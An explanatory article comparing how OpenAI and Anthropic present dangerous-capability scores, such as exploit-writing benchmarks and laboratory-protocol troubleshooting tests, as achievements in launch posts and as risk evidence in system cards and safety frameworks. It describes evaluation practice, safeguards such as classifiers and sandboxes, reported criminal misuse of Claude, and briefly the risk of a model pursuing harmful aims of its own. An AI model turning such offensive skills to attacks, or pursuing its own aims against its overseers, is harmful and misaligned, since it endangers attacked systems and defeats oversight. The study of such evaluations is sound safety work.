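# Dangerous-capability scores presented as achievements and as warnings

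## What are dangerous-capability scores, and where do developers publish them?

In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced a new model in a post titled *GPT-6 Astra*. The post advertised a perfect score for writing software exploits and also carried the company's highest designation of cyber risk. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, for instance to run commands on someone else's computer. The perfect score is an example of a dangerous-capability score, which is a result on a test of a skill that could help someone cause serious harm, so a higher score can mean more risk. OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Google DeepMind (which makes Gemini) all run such tests and publish results in several documents for different readers.

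A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and on most benchmarks it is obvious whether a higher score is better. A model that solves more mathematics problems, for example, is more useful to nearly everyone who might pay for it. Some tests count mistakes, such as invented facts, and developers print "lower is better" beside those results. A higher score for writing exploits can be good or bad, because a bank's security team can use the model to find holes in its own software and fix them sooner, but a thief can use the same model to find the same holes. Such skills are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI acknowledged this in the Astra post, writing that the model's skill with zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, can help defenders but "also creates a need for stronger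 safeguards".

### The main kinds of test

Computer security tests are usually capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, puzzles that the player solves by exploiting a flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. In an easy one, a practice website shows a customer's receipt at a web address ending in 12. The site doesn't check who is making the request, so when the player changes the 12 to 13, the next customer's receipt appears with the hidden string printed on it. The string proves that the break-in worked, so a program can mark the answer. In tests closer to real attacks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, testers give the model a known vulnerability in real software and ask for a working exploit.

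Developers can present CTF results as a warning or as an advertisement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI's score on these challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI published the increase with a warning that some upcoming models might be able to assist with complex intrusions.

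Biology tests often ask a model to find the fault in a laboratory protocol, the step-by-step recipe for an experiment. In a harmless example, a student wants to sort DNA fragments by size by drawing them through a slab of gel with an electric current. The protocol tells her to load the samples at the positive end, and she finishes with an empty gel. The model must work out that DNA is negatively charged, so it moved towards the positive electrode and straight out of the gel, and that the samples belong at the other end. Safety testers are interested in these questions because written protocols leave out much of what experienced scientists know about failed experiments. A model that supplies this knowledge could help an untrained person with bad intentions as well as a graduate student with an empty gel. OpenAI listed two such tests, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, under its safety framework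 in the GPT-5.2 system card, along with a test of troubleshooting in virology.

Tests of persuasion measure whether a model can change people's opinions. Volunteers might rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agree that schools should start an hour later. One group then reads an argument written by the model, another reads one written by a person, and a third reads something unrelated. Everyone answers again, and the testers compare the average shift in each group. Both a public-health campaign and a propagandist could use a model that scores well. OpenAI's safety framework, as revised in 2025, does not cover persuasion. The company instead relies on its general rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

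### From a test run to a verdict

The percentage a model scores on these exercises can depend heavily on choices the testers make beforehand. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, attempts and computing time they use to get a model's best performance. Poor elicitation gives a low score, which can make a model seem safer than it is. In the change log for its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations in the framework's first year lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model answers several times and the testers keep the best answer. The company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, found that only seven developers' policies covered elicitation, while twelve covered accountability.

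Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 allows a single try. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code.

The score also depends on which version of the model is tested. A publicly available model refuses many dangerous requests, and if testers count each refusal as a failure, the score understates what the model can do. Testers can avoid this by using a helpful-only model, a test version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI ran Astra's exploit tests "without production safeguards", which could mean either a helpful-only model or the ordinary model with its outer filters switched off.

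A percentage score still needs a comparison to be meaningful. A human baseline is the score of human experts on the same test, and a model's 60% means something different if experts score 30% than if they score 90%. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. If 20 in 100 novices finished an exercise with a search engine and 35 in 100 finished it with the model, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. The result depends heavily on which tools are used for comparison. For one of its weapons thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. With that fixed starting point, a new model can't appear harmless merely because last year's was nearly as good.

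A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. A rule-out is a finding that a model has not reached a threshold. Test results often leave wide uncertainty about whether a model has reached one. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the top cyber level for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It determined that the model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confident rule-outs were getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

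Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict what users can obtain from a model. In 2024, Anthropic planned its safeguards in layers. Access controls determine which protections apply to which users. Classifiers, AI models that scan text for dangerous content, check requests and answers in real time, and slower monitors review the conversations afterwards. The plan also includes a procedure for patching jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer what it should refuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends safeguards to the research stage, where the company confines models to sandboxes, computing environments cut off from outside systems. A score from a run without safeguards therefore measures what the model can do, which may be far more than an ordinary customer can get from it.

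### Who writes what, and for whom

A launch post is a developer's public announcement of a new model or product. It often includes comparison tables, prices and praise from early users. Developers write it for people who are deciding whether to buy the model or switch to it, but journalists read it too. A product page serves a similar purpose for a single tool and a narrower group of buyers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* is the product page for a security model that the company introduced in November 2026. It has a link for joining the model's access programme next to a link to the system card. A security team can use the page to decide whether to apply. OpenAI filed it under "Product", "Security" and "Safety".

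A system card is the developer's longer report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and it usually appears on the same day as the launch post. The company's staff write it, sometimes with sections on the work of outside testers. It suits researchers, officials and customers' security staff, who want to judge whether the developer had good grounds for releasing the model with the safeguards it chose. The chapter they need may come late in the report. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on the safety framework begins on page 71, after chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment, although a summary near the front gives the cyber rating. OpenAI also published that summary separately as *Safety overview* (2026), where the rating is the first of seven points.

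Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each release. It covers all the company's public models and some that only its staff can use. Internal experts draft it, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety framework approve it. It explains how the company decided whether to keep developing and deploying its models, including whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, devotes its first long chapter to the danger that a model might pursue harmful aims of its own in high-stakes settings. CTF percentages are only indirectly relevant to that danger.

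All of these documents rely on the safety framework, a developer's written policy that ties levels of capability to required safeguards. Company leaders adopt it in advance to guide their later decisions about training, security and release. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the responsible officer propose changes and the board approves them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for the European Union's AI Act and for recent laws in California and New York.

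Frameworks mostly describe their thresholds in words. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, noted that OpenAI's text leaves out the details of its capability tests. Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. So no percentage in a launch post is itself a threshold, and people at the company have to judge what the scores show together. Before giving Astra the top cyber rating, OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert-led attempts to break into a well-defended browser and operating system.

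### How three developers name their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's current scheme, which tracks three categories of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open up unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

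A High rating in biology and chemistry requires OpenAI to tighten its security, and to add safeguards against misuse before outsiders use the model. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls. The 2025 text did not specify the response to a Critical rating. OpenAI later specified it for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, which called for protection against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model, both during development and after release.

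The High label is no longer rare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied it to all three models in the family, including the cheapest, for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. The scheme may soon change, as Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a new version was under way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still organises its chapters around High and Critical.

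Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two tiers, Critical Capability Levels and, in certain domains only, Tracked Capability Levels. The company announced the tracked levels on 17 April 2026 in a note added to its post on the preceding version (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to the outside summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model reaches a tracked level when its risks are significant but not yet critical, and the company then assesses and reduces those risks in proportion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote their own definitions of "critical", so a model at OpenAI's Critical level might not reach one of Google DeepMind's.

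Anthropic used to number its levels. Its first policy, in 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the next level's protections in place in time. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. "ASL-3" survives as a name for a set of existing protections. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, describes four thresholds in words:

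- a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind;
- a model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy that catastrophic sabotage is plausible;
- AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

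For the last of these, Anthropic currently tests only AI research. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of progress and progress looked set to accelerate further. None of the four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, so Anthropic has no cyber threshold for an exploit-writing score like Astra's, which helped move that model to OpenAI's top level.

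## How do security scores appear in launch posts and in risk reports?

For each of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, released between September 2025 and September 2026, the developer reported at least one security result in both the launch material for customers and the system card. The launch material showed the result beside weaker models' scores, so it read as progress. The system card also compared it with harder tests or a capability threshold, which could make the same figure look modest or leave it with little bearing on the developer's decision. The launch material often mentioned the danger too, so the two kinds of document overlap more than their purposes suggest.

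### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic left hacking scores out of the text of its main announcement, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*. The company called the model "the best coding model in the world" and described its security skills only through testimonials from two customers. One reported that the model had cut its average "vulnerability intake time" by 44%. The other praised it for inventing attack scenarios for red teaming, in which security staff rehearse attacks on their own organisation. The last line linked to a separate post on cybersecurity.

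The scores were in that separate post, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), dated 3 October. Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a benchmark drawn from past capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions. With ten attempts at each challenge, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of them. Sonnet 3.7, released that February, had solved 35.9% with the same number of attempts, and Anthropic highlighted the doubling. It also reported that Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt per challenge than Claude Opus 4.1, its top model of two months earlier, did with ten. On one challenge, Sonnet 4.5 took 38 minutes to do work that Anthropic thought would take a skilled person at least an hour.

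In a second benchmark, CyberGym, the model reads a description of an old flaw in a real open-source program and tries to reproduce it. Under the public leaderboard's spending limit of $2 per flaw, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 28.9% of the time. When Anthropic lifted the limit and allowed 30 attempts, the rate rose to 66.7%, at a cost of about $45 per task. Although the post is for defenders, Anthropic justified the conditions behind the higher score by arguing that real attackers rarely stop at $2.

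Anthropic discussed the danger in this post before giving any scores. It described a spying operation against telecommunications companies and a criminal who had used Claude to run a large data-extortion scheme that would previously have needed a team. It concluded that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity and that defenders should start experimenting now. It also said that its researchers had trained the model to find and patch flaws, and had avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers.

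Cybench fits that purpose awkwardly, because a model earns its points there mostly by breaking in. When Anthropic asked Sonnet 4.5 to patch flaws from CyberGym, 15% of its patches matched the human-written ones, as judged by Claude itself. That figure may be too low, since programmers can often fix a flaw in several valid ways. Even so, the post offers far stronger evidence that the model can find and exploit flaws than that it can fix them.

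Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 contains the same Cybench results as the launch post, plotted by number of attempts. Anthropic's wording in this part of the card is just as admiring. It called Sonnet 4.5 "clearly the best model on capture-the-flag challenges to date" and noted that it passed 80% with 30 attempts. It classed Cybench and CyberGym as "general cyber evaluations" and again argued for helping defenders.

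The card qualifies one of the CyberGym results. In the post, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 found previously unknown flaws in 5% of programs with one attempt, up from about 2% for Sonnet 4, and in over 33% with 30 attempts. In the card, Anthropic added that with 30 attempts, newer models had become less likely than older ones to find such flaws. It attributed the decline to newer models being better at finding the flaw described to them, which left fewer chances to find another by accident. If that is right, the decline is harmless, but the measure still did not rise with every new model.

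The next part of the card, on advanced risks, addresses catastrophe. Anthropic worried that groups with few resources could carry out more high-consequence attacks, that smaller attacks such as ransomware could surge, and that states and other sophisticated attackers could run stronger operations. It used harder tests for these risks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive security skills, helped build 23 private challenges, and Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on the expert-level ones. Carnegie Mellon University helped design simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, where the model had to break in and steal the most valuable data. On five of these networks, neither Sonnet 4.5 nor any earlier Claude model obtained anything of value.

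Anthropic concluded from these failures and from expert testers' impressions that current models "do not yet" have the abilities needed to make cyber catastrophes substantially more frequent or larger. The 76.5% score was weak evidence either way. The post for defenders left out the tests that supported this conclusion, so its readers saw how fast the model had improved on public puzzles but not where it still failed. Anthropic had no cyber threshold then either, so no score could have automatically triggered stronger safeguards.

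"Not yet" was also a fairly weak conclusion, for reasons found in the card itself. On the simulated networks, Anthropic gave the model ordinary command-line tools instead of a specialised harness, which is supporting software that researchers had built to improve models' results on these networks. The company thought the models had improved enough to do without it. But failing without the harness is weaker evidence of inability than failing with it. Anthropic also wrote that more attempts, looser limits and better supporting software might reveal much more skill. It expected further progress, "potentially quite quickly", and noted that only seven months separated Sonnet 3.7 from Sonnet 4.5.

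### GPT-5.2-Codex

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI published a launch post and a system card for a new coding model, and used the same CTF test in both. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* (2025), charts results on professional-level challenges under the heading "Advancing the cyber frontier". The text around the chart gives no percentages, but describes a sharp jump with GPT-5-Codex, another with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and "now a third jump" with the new model. The post compares the model only with OpenAI's own earlier products and emphasizes how steeply the scores have risen.

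In the third paragraph of this launch post, OpenAI also wrote that the model's security skills "raise new dual-use risks" and that the model had not reached the High level. Beside the chart, OpenAI repeated that the model was below High and said that it was now preparing for each new model as though it could reach that level. A customer who read only the launch post would have learned that the model was OpenAI's strongest at hacking and that the company had judged it to be below the threshold.

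The post's example of a benefit comes from an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at the software company Privy, used it to study a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Simply asking the model to find the flaw didn't work. He then led it through the usual steps of a security investigation and within a week found previously unknown vulnerabilities, which he reported to React's developers. OpenAI presented this as proof that AI can speed up defensive work. It is good evidence that a model can help an expert, but it doesn't show that the third jump on the chart made the newer model more useful to defenders.

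OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives the reasons for the rating. A model is rated High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, which it could do by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that the attackers always needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and doing all this consistently. It chose a benchmark to represent each skill, using the professional CTF test for finding advanced exploits.

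OpenAI treated excellent results on all three benchmarks as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. It explained that CTF exercises test isolated skills and follow attack paths their designers planned in advance, while a real campaign also involves deceiving people, hiding from defenders and adapting when they respond. The test charted in the launch post could therefore only have ruled out a High rating.

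In the launch post, OpenAI described the test as measuring "how often the model can solve" the challenges. According to the system card, OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on every attempt would score about 72% (1 − 0.9¹²). That may be a fair picture for a user with time to keep trying, but it reveals little about the consistency that OpenAI looks for in a High model. To assess consistency, OpenAI used single attempts at breaking into web applications, and it judged the model strong but still too prone to mistakes.

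GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on the Cyber Range, the most realistic of the three benchmarks. In this test, the model must attack 11 simulated networks from start to finish. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded at least once on 72.7% of them, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That difference is only one network, eight against nine, so it is little evidence of a decline in ability, and GPT-5.2-Codex did solve one network that no earlier model had solved. But the scores don't show a third jump, and OpenAI left this benchmark out of the launch post.

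Irregular's tests gave similar results. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in about 80% of runs on the company's separate exercises in finding flaws and attacking networks, but solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which require a model to plan and carry out an attack in many stages. Based on all the results, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership decided that the model was not consistent enough to reach High. The launch post and the system card agree on that verdict, but the launch post presents the one test on which progress looked steepest.

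### GPT-6 Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, and by September it had one that it rated Critical. It also stopped using the professional CTF test, because the newest models solved nearly everything in it, and ExploitBench became the main score it quoted. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, it advertised the model as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as much output, so the claim was partly about cost.

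ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, a model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the official fix. It earns partial credit for progress and full credit if it runs code of its choice. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and combined the results, and Astra reached 100% even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried.

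This result appears in the second paragraph of the launch post. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" ExploitBench in the same sentence as a 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model learns to cope with unfamiliar environments. A score on a mathematics benchmark comes just before. Beside these scores, the 100% looks like another test the model has passed, and the opening doesn't explain what an exploit is or why someone might worry about it. The Critical rating appears much further down, after sections on computer use, office work, coding and science. There OpenAI compared the 100% with Sol's 78.5% and admitted that Astra might have seen some of the flaws during training.

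Two days earlier, in its *Path to Astra* post of 1 September, OpenAI had used the same score to argue for the Critical rating. It gave the perfect score as an example of how far Astra's cyber abilities had advanced, then set out its doubts about the benchmark in the next paragraph. OpenAI had already warned the public on 7 August, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating. People who followed its security announcements therefore saw the warning almost four weeks before the launch. Most buyers probably don't follow those announcements and would first have seen the score in the launch post.

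The launch-day passages that a hurried reader is most likely to see give the score or the rating, but not both. The opening of the launch post includes the 100% score but leaves out the rating, while OpenAI's safety overview gives the rating without any exploit scores.

The 100% score also reflects a capability that ordinary customers could not buy. *Path to Astra* says that the results reflected what users could do through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work, and "not the default production configuration". At launch, the standard version of Astra would review code for flaws and patch them, but OpenAI said that it would refuse to write even a demonstration exploit. OpenAI was therefore advertising a skill that its safeguards were largely meant to block. It planned to loosen these limits for defenders in the following weeks.

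In the system card, OpenAI went further and wrote that the ExploitBench results "may be artificially inflated". In one example it gave, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been assigned, then succeeded by exploiting a different published flaw it recalled from memory. To reduce the problem, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it.

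Memory may account for only part of the drop from 100% to 39.0%. In a footnote to the launch post, OpenAI explained that some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules, so the highest possible score is unknown. Astra's score is about seven times the 5.5% listed in the launch table for the older model, Sol. In the same footnote, OpenAI attributes Sol's figure to a limit on the number of steps and reports that Sol reached 11.5% in a run that allowed more steps. Astra's score is a little over three times that.

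The table below sets Astra's results beside Sol's on the tests that bear most closely on the rating.

| Test | What the model faces | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | In the launch post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known browser flaws | 100% | 78.5% | Yes, in the opening |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 20 recent browser flaws | 39.0% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with more steps | Yes, in the closing table |
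| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws in many kinds of software | 42.4% | 30.3% | Yes |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets inspired by OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | No |
| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges on current software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 | No |
| CyScenarioBench | 10 attacks with many stages | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | No |

OpenAI opened the launch post with the one perfect result. It also included less flattering figures, 39.0% and 42.4%, but left out the outside testers' scores.

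The Critical rating is based mainly on tests that don't produce a percentage score. OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both with strong defences, by finding unknown flaws and breaking in. The company's experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it broke into the official version after 12 more hours. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

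The same card gives reason to doubt the advertised score and supports the more alarming conclusion. If Astra had memorised some of the answers to ExploitBench, its 100% score is less impressive. The warning still holds, because the flaws in the browser and the operating system were new, so the model could not have memorised them.

Irregular's independent results mostly support OpenAI's account of a large increase. Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), while Sol solved 34 (15%). The challenges use real products with no planted flaws. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges (Sol's was 14%), 30% on medium ones (15%) and 39% on hard ones (17%). It found unknown flaws in products including a common database system and an up-to-date mobile device. It also succeeded at least once on nine of ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench,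 where GPT-5.2-Codex had solved none the previous December.

Irregular judged that attackers using Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but it saw no successful attacks on targets with all their defences in place. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top difficulty class. When Astra exploited a browser in these tests, Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the layer that keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer.

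This fits poorly with the Critical threshold, one of whose two forms requires a model to break into "many hardened real-world critical systems" without help. OpenAI's experts reported success against hardened targets and Irregular did not, though they may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI also let Astra work for more than a day with up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, which may be more time and assistance than it had in Irregular's tests. OpenAI printed Irregular's negative finding in the system card and kept the rating. That seems reasonable for a safety decision, where underrating the model would be the worse mistake, but OpenAI described successful attacks on only two hardened products, which may not count as "many".

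### The November 2026 launches

The latest launch posts from both companies do not open with hacking scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from 17 November, carries the slogan "A new standard for professional work" and opens with better results at lower cost. Cybersecurity is the fifth of its seven headings. The safeguards have also become part of the commercial news. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported the price cut together with OpenAI's warning that stricter cyber safeguards might interfere with some security testing.

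OpenAI also made its system card for GPT-6.2 easier to interpret by separating the tests that informed its assessment of Critical cyber capabilities from "additional informational assessments". In the Astra card, it had put all the cyber tests under one heading, and readers had to work out for themselves how much weight a perfect ExploitBench score had carried.

Anthropic now releases one underlying model under two names, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The post opens with achievements in software engineering, electronics, physics and mathematics. Anthropic's June launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), had put the warning and the boast much closer together. Anthropic wrote that, without safeguards,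 people could misuse Fable's skills "to cause serious damage", and in the next paragraph claimed that Mythos had the world's strongest cybersecurity capabilities.

Selling one model under two names makes it easier to attach a score to the wrong product. OpenAI listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4% on ExploitGym in the results table of its Astra launch post. It explained in a footnote that the score came from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, which most of Anthropic's customers cannot use.

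## How do laboratory-protocol and protein-design scores appear in each?

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic used the same biology benchmark, ProtocolQA, to assess weapons risk and to market Claude to scientists. ProtocolQA is a multiple-choice test in which a model reads about a laboratory protocol that has gone wrong and must pick the right correction. In the September system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model did about as well as an older Claude model. In a launch post three weeks later, it reported a gain of nine percentage points and a score above the human baseline. The two results are compatible because Anthropic compared the model with a different predecessor in each document.

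### ProtocolQA in the system card

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research tasks from the research organisation FutureHouse. Anthropic used four of these tasks in the Sonnet 4.5 card: correcting protocols, reading scientific figures, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning, a routine way of copying pieces of DNA. The tasks cover general biology, but Anthropic listed them among its tests of whether a model could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, the danger its ASL-3 protections address.

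Anthropic set the threshold at human level for all four tasks. It showed Sonnet 4.5 ten worked examples before the questions and gave it no search engine or biology software. The model reached or exceeded the human baseline on three of the four tasks. Its results were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.1, but slightly worse on cloning.

Three out of four is below the threshold, but Anthropic did not treat the result as reassuring. Most of its tests can only help rule out a dangerous capability, and a high score shows only that the test can no longer be used that way. This had already happened with other biology tests. Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.7% on a virology troubleshooting test, compared with an expert average of 22.1%, and Anthropic wrote that the test was no longer valid for ruling out the capability.

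The similarity to Opus 4.1 mattered more to Anthropic's decision. The company ran no uplift study on Sonnet 4.5 and brought in no outside experts to test its biology skills. It relied on comparing the model's automated scores with those of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which already had ASL-3 protections, and decided that a model with similar scores needed the same protections.

When discussing another biology test in the same card, Anthropic warned that comparing each model with the one before can produce a "frog-boiling effect", in which a series of small changes hides the crossing of an important threshold.

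### ProtocolQA in the launch post

In October, Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences, which connects Claude to scientific databases and software and includes ready-made instructions for common research tasks. Anthropic first reported that the model itself had improved, with Sonnet 4.5 scoring 0.83 on ProtocolQA, compared with 0.79 for people and 0.74 for Sonnet 4. It called the model "significantly better than previous models at a range of life sciences tasks" and reported a similar gain on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis.

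Sonnet 4 was a natural choice for the comparison, because Sonnet 4.5 was its direct successor and many customers would have been upgrading from it. The launch post doesn't mention Opus 4.1, another previous model, although Anthropic had just reported that Sonnet 4.5 was no better than Opus 4.1 on this benchmark. If the test runs behind the two documents were comparable, a laboratory gained a better assistant for protocols by switching from Sonnet 4, but not by switching from Opus 4.1.

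Sonnet 4.5's lead over people was also small. OpenAI's later adaptation of ProtocolQA has 108 questions. If Anthropic used a set of that size, Sonnet 4.5 answered about ten more questions correctly than Sonnet 4 and about four more than the human baseline. A four-question difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic also advertised its result on a single task, whereas the system card required human-level performance on all four. The same performance can therefore count as better than human in the launch post and fall below the threshold in the system card. Anthropic did not tell the scientists reading the post that it used the same benchmark to test for weapons risk.

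### OpenAI's open-ended version

A multiple-choice test gives away part of the answer. In the earlier example of the empty gel, the student loaded her DNA samples at the wrong end. If one of the listed options is "load the samples at the negative end", a model only has to recognise it. Without the list, the model has to work out that the samples ran off the gel and explain how to prevent it.

For its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI ran a version of ProtocolQA in which models write short answers to 108 of FutureHouse's questions. Each question presents a commonly published protocol with a serious error added, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI considered this version harder and more realistic. It also gave the test to 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers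 scored 54%. Every model OpenAI tested scored below both.

In October 2025, Anthropic's customers read that AI had overtaken people on ProtocolQA. Four months later, OpenAI's system card reported that its models scored below experts on an open-ended test built from the same questions. The companies tested different models and different groups of people, so the change in format may not explain the whole reversal. But it clearly made the test harder, since the human score fell from 79% to 42%. The open-ended version is also closer to real use, because a scientist with a failed experiment or someone with bad intentions would not have a list of answers to choose from.

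Newer benchmarks have moved in the same direction. *K-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing AI with real requests from scientists, describes LABBench2, a successor to LAB-Bench in which models write their own answers to questions set in more realistic contexts. It also describes a benchmark from the laboratory-software company Benchling that draws its tasks from changes scientists made to published protocols.

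Despite the lower result on open-ended ProtocolQA, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology and chemistry, as it had the other GPT-5 models. All the tested models beat the expert median on a virology troubleshooting test. OpenAI also used TroubleshootingBench, which avoids well-known published procedures. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about each. OpenAI gave the test to 12 experts and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold.

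### GPT-Rosalind and its two kinds of test

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) includes tests of both benefit and danger for a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences. The chapter "Beneficial Capability Evaluations" comes before the chapter on the safety framework. OpenAI explained that the beneficial tests measure the research tasks it had designed the model to improve, while it interprets the other tests against thresholds for severe harm. In both chapters, it wrote that a higher score indicates higher capability.

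Tests of laboratory work appear in both chapters. The table's expert scores for ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench come from the February card because OpenAI left them out of this one.

| Test | Chapter | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labwork Bench | Benefit | 63.2% | 55.8% | None |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Risk | 36.4% | 37.3% | Expert median: 42% |
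| TroubleshootingBench | Risk | 53.3% | 44.1% | 80th-percentile expert: 36.4% |
| Protein-binding prediction | Risk | 3.1% | 0.4% | Level of concern: 50% |

Labwork Bench tests whether a model can predict how a change to a real laboratory protocol will affect the result. OpenAI mentioned troubleshooting as one of the benchmark's purposes, so it overlaps substantially with the two troubleshooting tests in the risk chapter. In its launch post, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, OpenAI advertised the rise in score from 55.8% to 63.2% as progress in helping scientists with real laboratory work.

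The scores don't suggest that OpenAI presented its impressive results as benefits and its weak ones as risks. Rosalind gained 9.2 points on TroubleshootingBench, more than it gained on Labwork Bench, and scored well above the level OpenAI derived from expert scores. Its small drop on ProtocolQA amounts to about one question in 108. But the June card omits the expert scores, so someone reading only that card couldn't tell that 36.4% on one test was below most experts and 53.3% on the other was above most of them.

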